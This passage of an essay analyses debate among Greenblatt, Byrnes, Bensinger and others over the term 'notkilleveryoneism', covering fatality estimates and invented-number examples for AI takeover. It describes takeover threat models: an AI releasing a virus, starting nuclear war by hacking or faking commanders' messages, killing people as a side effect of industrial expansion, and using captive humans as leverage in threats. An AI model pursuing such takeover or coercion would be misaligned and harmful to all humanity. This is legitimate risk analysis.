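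The same reader pointed out that if an AI's tiny motives matter, so do those that could lead to harm. An AI might slightly want to cure cancer or make the Earth beautiful, and do so in a way that kills all humans. Greenblatt replied that it would take few resources to keep people alive while doing something else with the planet.

The trade argument has its own problems. Another participant noted that the buyers might not want living humans. Some might be curious about us and prefer a pristine copy in storage to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Humans in other branches may also have little to offer, because if aligning an AI is very hard, few branches succeed, and those few would have to rescue all the others. Critics have compared this hope to that of a lifelong smoker who wants to join other people's insurance pool against cancer. A commenter on the Redwood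 Research version of the notes estimated a chance of no more than 10–15% that an AI would have even a little reason to care, from kindness or trade.

Neither reason does much to protect people during the takeover itself. An AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and one of Greenblatt's readers argued that a killer virus would remove all these threats at once. Greenblatt said that coups are surprisingly bloodless and that an AI could gain power slowly without provoking anyone. But coup leaders usually want a population to govern, and an AI with enough robots doesn't need one. Another reader observed that an AI might turn humanity's existing weapons against it, starting a nuclear war by breaking into computers or faking messages from commanders. People's best hope of surviving may therefore be an AI that wins so easily that it doesn't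 need to kill them.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* expected fewer outcomes in the middle, where AI kills some people but not nearly everyone. Levin compared a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills half the passengers. He also argued that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so an AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. He estimated a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Given a takeover, this comes to an average death toll of about 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. However, Levin puts extinction and a tiny remnant in the same category, so we can't tell from his estimates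 how often "everyone" would be literally true.

### "Putin not-kill-everybodyism"

Greenblatt thinks it is misleading to say "notkilleveryoneism" if you don't regard the death of literally everyone as a central outcome of a takeover. He compares this to someone working on "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism" who would have to admit that Vladimir Putin is unlikely to kill every American. This person mostly wants to stop Putin from gaining power because that could lead to a war that kills more than ten million people and leave bad people in charge for a long time. You might reasonably wonder why they chose a name that doesn't describe those concerns.

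Greenblatt later added that he was comparing the two communication problems, not the two dangers. Even so, the comparison is harsher than his own estimates justify. Hardly anyone thinks that a more powerful Putin would have a one-in-four chance of killing every American, but Greenblatt gives roughly that chance of extinction after an AI takeover. It can also be reasonable to name work after its worst case. A dam inspector may say that the job is to stop the dam from drowning the town, even if most leaks would only flood a few cellars. Such a name becomes a problem when listeners assume that the worst case is the usual one, which they easily could with a danger they know nothing about.

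Byrnes tried to separate the name from the forecast. As he understood it, Greenblatt could accept "notkilleveryoneism" as the name of a problem to work on. Greenblatt would also engage with people who put the chance of an AI takeover far above 90%, although both men thought that too high. The mistake would be to argue that we should work on notkilleveryoneism because AI is more than 90% likely to kill everyone, when the 90% was for takeover. Byrnes didn't think he had said this, but promised to be careful.

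Greenblatt also thought people should be careful with the word itself unless they were confident that misaligned AI would kill literally everyone, or had at least considered the arguments against it. Byrnes said he doesn't use the word, though he sometimes writes about "extinction risk". When he searched his writing, he found that he had nearly always used "extinction" in vague statements without a number, and saw nothing he wanted to change.

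The objection therefore applies less to the people who popularised the word than to sympathisers who borrowed it. Someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone can use "notkilleveryoneism" literally.

### Whether Yudkowsky and Soares meant it

Byrnes had written that he didn't think anyone was being disingenuous. Greenblatt wasn't sure he agreed. He felt that Soares and Yudkowsky had been somewhat disingenuous, at least in the past, because they often talked about literally all humans dying but would admit when pressed that an AI might not kill everyone. He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he sometimes mentions "the possibility of being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later", which Yudkowsky thought covered most of the relevant hopes and fears without getting too weird for his audience. He also quoted Soares, who was "somewhat persuaded" that people could be misled if they weren't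 told that an AI might store their brain states, and that the AI or some aliens might later run them, perhaps in a zoo.

These remarks are a smaller concession than Greenblatt suggests. Most people would say that an AI had killed them if it destroyed their body and kept a recording of their brain, whatever aliens did with the recording a billion years later. Bensinger, speaking for himself, made the same distinction. He said that if people at MIRI thought an AI was likely to leave a few humans *biologically* alive, he didn't think they would be comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone. He found it implausible that an AI would do this. He also gave about even odds that an AI wouldn't store any brain states for long. If it did store them for trade, he thought there was less than a 1% chance that a sale to aliens would lead to a flourishing human civilisation.

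Greenblatt answers that keeping humans physically alive wouldn't take an AI many more resources than storing them. An AI with a reason to store them might well keep them alive instead, especially if its reason was to give people what they want. This may show that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about survivors, but not that they were insincere.

His other complaint is more convincing. He suspected that Soares hadn't thought much about exactly how everyone would die before insisting that everyone would. This detail matters little to Soares and Yudkowsky, because they are longtermists and humanity loses its future either way. But it may matter a great deal to other people. Someone who expects AIs to end up in control and humans to live comfortably under them might oppose a ban on superintelligence until they heard that superintelligence would kill their family. If that forecast changes their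 mind, whoever makes it should have checked it carefully.

What counts as death is also debatable. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI digitises people without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. One reader thought that many people, including religious people who hope their souls will live on, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than ordinary death. On that view, AI might have killed everyone, or done something worse, even in a future full of contented digital humans. Greenblatt doubted that the definition made much difference to his estimates.

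### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, and that if one happens, there is a 40% chance that everyone dies. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance of a takeover that kills everyone is then 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, and the chance of a takeover with survivors is 18%. Read literally, "notkilleveryoneism" covers only the 12%, which is less than half of the takeover risk.

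How much it misses depends on the chance that a takeover kills everyone. The table varies only that chance and keeps the invented 30% chance of takeover.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Takeover and extinction | Takeover with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 40% (invented) | 12% | 18% |
| 95% (invented) | 28.5% | 1.5% |

The blunt word covers almost all of the problem for a person in the bottom row, but leaves out three-quarters of it for a person in the top row.

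The gap is smaller if you count deaths. Suppose that, in the middle row, a takeover with survivors kills half of the world's eight billion people. The 12% chance of extinction then accounts for 960 million expected deaths, and the 18% chance of a takeover with survivors accounts for another 720 million. So the word covers more than half of the expected deaths, though less than half of the risk of takeover.

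The choice of target could also affect which plans look good. Suppose there is a 30% chance of takeover, and 40% of takeovers would kill everyone. One plan halves the chance of takeover to 15%. Another leaves it at 30% but makes AIs a little kinder, so that only 20% of takeovers kill everyone. Both plans cut the chance of extinction from 12% to 6%, so a strict notkilleveryoneist should like them equally. But humans are twice as likely to lose control of the world under the second plan. This conflict may not come up often in practice. Greenblatt says that it probably shouldn't change what people do if they come to think extinction is 10% likely after a takeover rather than 90%, presumably because on most views the takeover itself is bad enough to be worth preventing.

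### "We are all going to die" anyway

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the word was misleading for a different reason. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, nostalgebraist asks who on earth would want to be a "not-notkilleveryoneist", and complains that the people who use these "regular-Joe words" don't mean what a regular Joe would mean by them. Nostalgebraist argues that everyone alive today will probably die within about a century, with or without AI, so saving everyone from death can't be the real aim. Nostalgebraist suspects that the aim is longtermist, and that the word's users are mainly worried about who will inherit the distant future.

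Byrnes answered that the possibility of AI killing all humans troubles "doomers" like him for two reasons. They fear it would lead to a long-term future they don't want, and they don't want AIs to murder them. Some of them have children who hope to grow up and have children of their own. He argued that the average person has every right not to be murdered and probably has no carefully considered opinion about the distant future. He saw nothing wrong with leading with the more intuitive reason, that people don't want to be murdered.

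Byrnes is clearly right on the main point. No court would excuse a murderer because the victim was going to die eventually. If an AI kills a ten-year-old next year, the child might lose seventy years of life, and that loss has nothing to do with longtermism. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguished the worry that everyone dies prematurely and suddenly within a hundred years from the worry that vastly fewer humans are born and thrive over the next five hundred years or more. The first would cause the second, but the second could also happen without anyone dying early.

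Nostalgebraist's complaint is stronger in that second scenario. Suppose an AI takes over, treats everyone alive very well, and prevents any more births. It never kills anybody, but in about 120 years no humans are left. A longtermist would call this a catastrophe on the scale of a massacre. People who only want to avoid being murdered could not object on that ground, though many of them would mind for other reasons, such as wanting grandchildren.

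The two reasons can also recommend different amounts of caution. If a 75-year-old were offered an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing old age (these numbers are invented too), they might accept out of self-interest, since without the AI they will probably be dead in fifteen years. A longtermist would refuse, because the 10% includes the loss of every future generation, and a delay of a few decades matters very little by comparison. So the appeal to not being murdered is honest, but it doesn't support everything a longtermist might want to do about AI. Someone who joins the cause for the first reason could reasonably leave it over how long the world should wait.

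Byrnes's defence also makes the literal meaning of "everyone" less important. If you don't want an AI to murder you and your children, a takeover that kills 99% of people is nearly as bad as one that kills them all, and the more relevant of Greenblatt's estimates is the 50% average death toll. Longtermists would care enormously whether a pandemic or a nuclear war killed 99% of people or all of them, because survivors could rebuild. After an AI takeover, survivors could rebuild only as far as the AI allowed, if at all. So neither longtermists nor people worried about their own families have much reason to distinguish, as the word does, between a takeover that kills everyone and one that kills almost everyone.

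### What the word leaves out

The largest omission is a future in which humans survive but lose control. Greenblatt says that even if a takeover doesn't cause extinction, it would leave humans disempowered and would likely make the long-term future much less good. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and mentions extinction as one example of how. "AI notdisempowereveryoneism" would be more accurate for people who agree with Dung, but it would lose the bluntness that was the point of the joke.

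The word also leaves out fates worse than death, since an AI that kept everyone alive to torment them would still satisfy notkilleveryoneism. Bensinger has pointed out that predicting death for everyone is a different claim from predicting death or something worse. Worse fates are less likely than extinction on most accounts, but the trade argument gives some reason to consider them. If powerful beings somewhere care enough about humans to trade for their survival, an AI could also threaten to hurt the humans under its control unless those beings offer more. Greenblatt mentions threats of this kind as one way that people could end up worse off than dead.

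Christiano suggested using the word only for the risk that your AI deliberately kills everyone, which would avoid some of these problems. Other areas of AI existential safety could then have their own names, and nobody would expect this one to cover loss of control or lasting suffering.

But how much of the extinction risk Christiano's definition covers depends on what "deliberately" means. In Greenblatt's estimate, 15 of the 25 percentage points of that risk come from industrial expansion, which would kill people mostly as a side effect. An AI that boils the oceans to run its factories may know that everyone will die without having their deaths as a goal. If "deliberately" includes anything the AI does knowingly, the definition still covers these cases. If the AI must want people dead, or kill them as a means to something else, the definition covers only about 10 of the 25 points, which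 is a risk of about 3% with the invented 30% chance of takeover.
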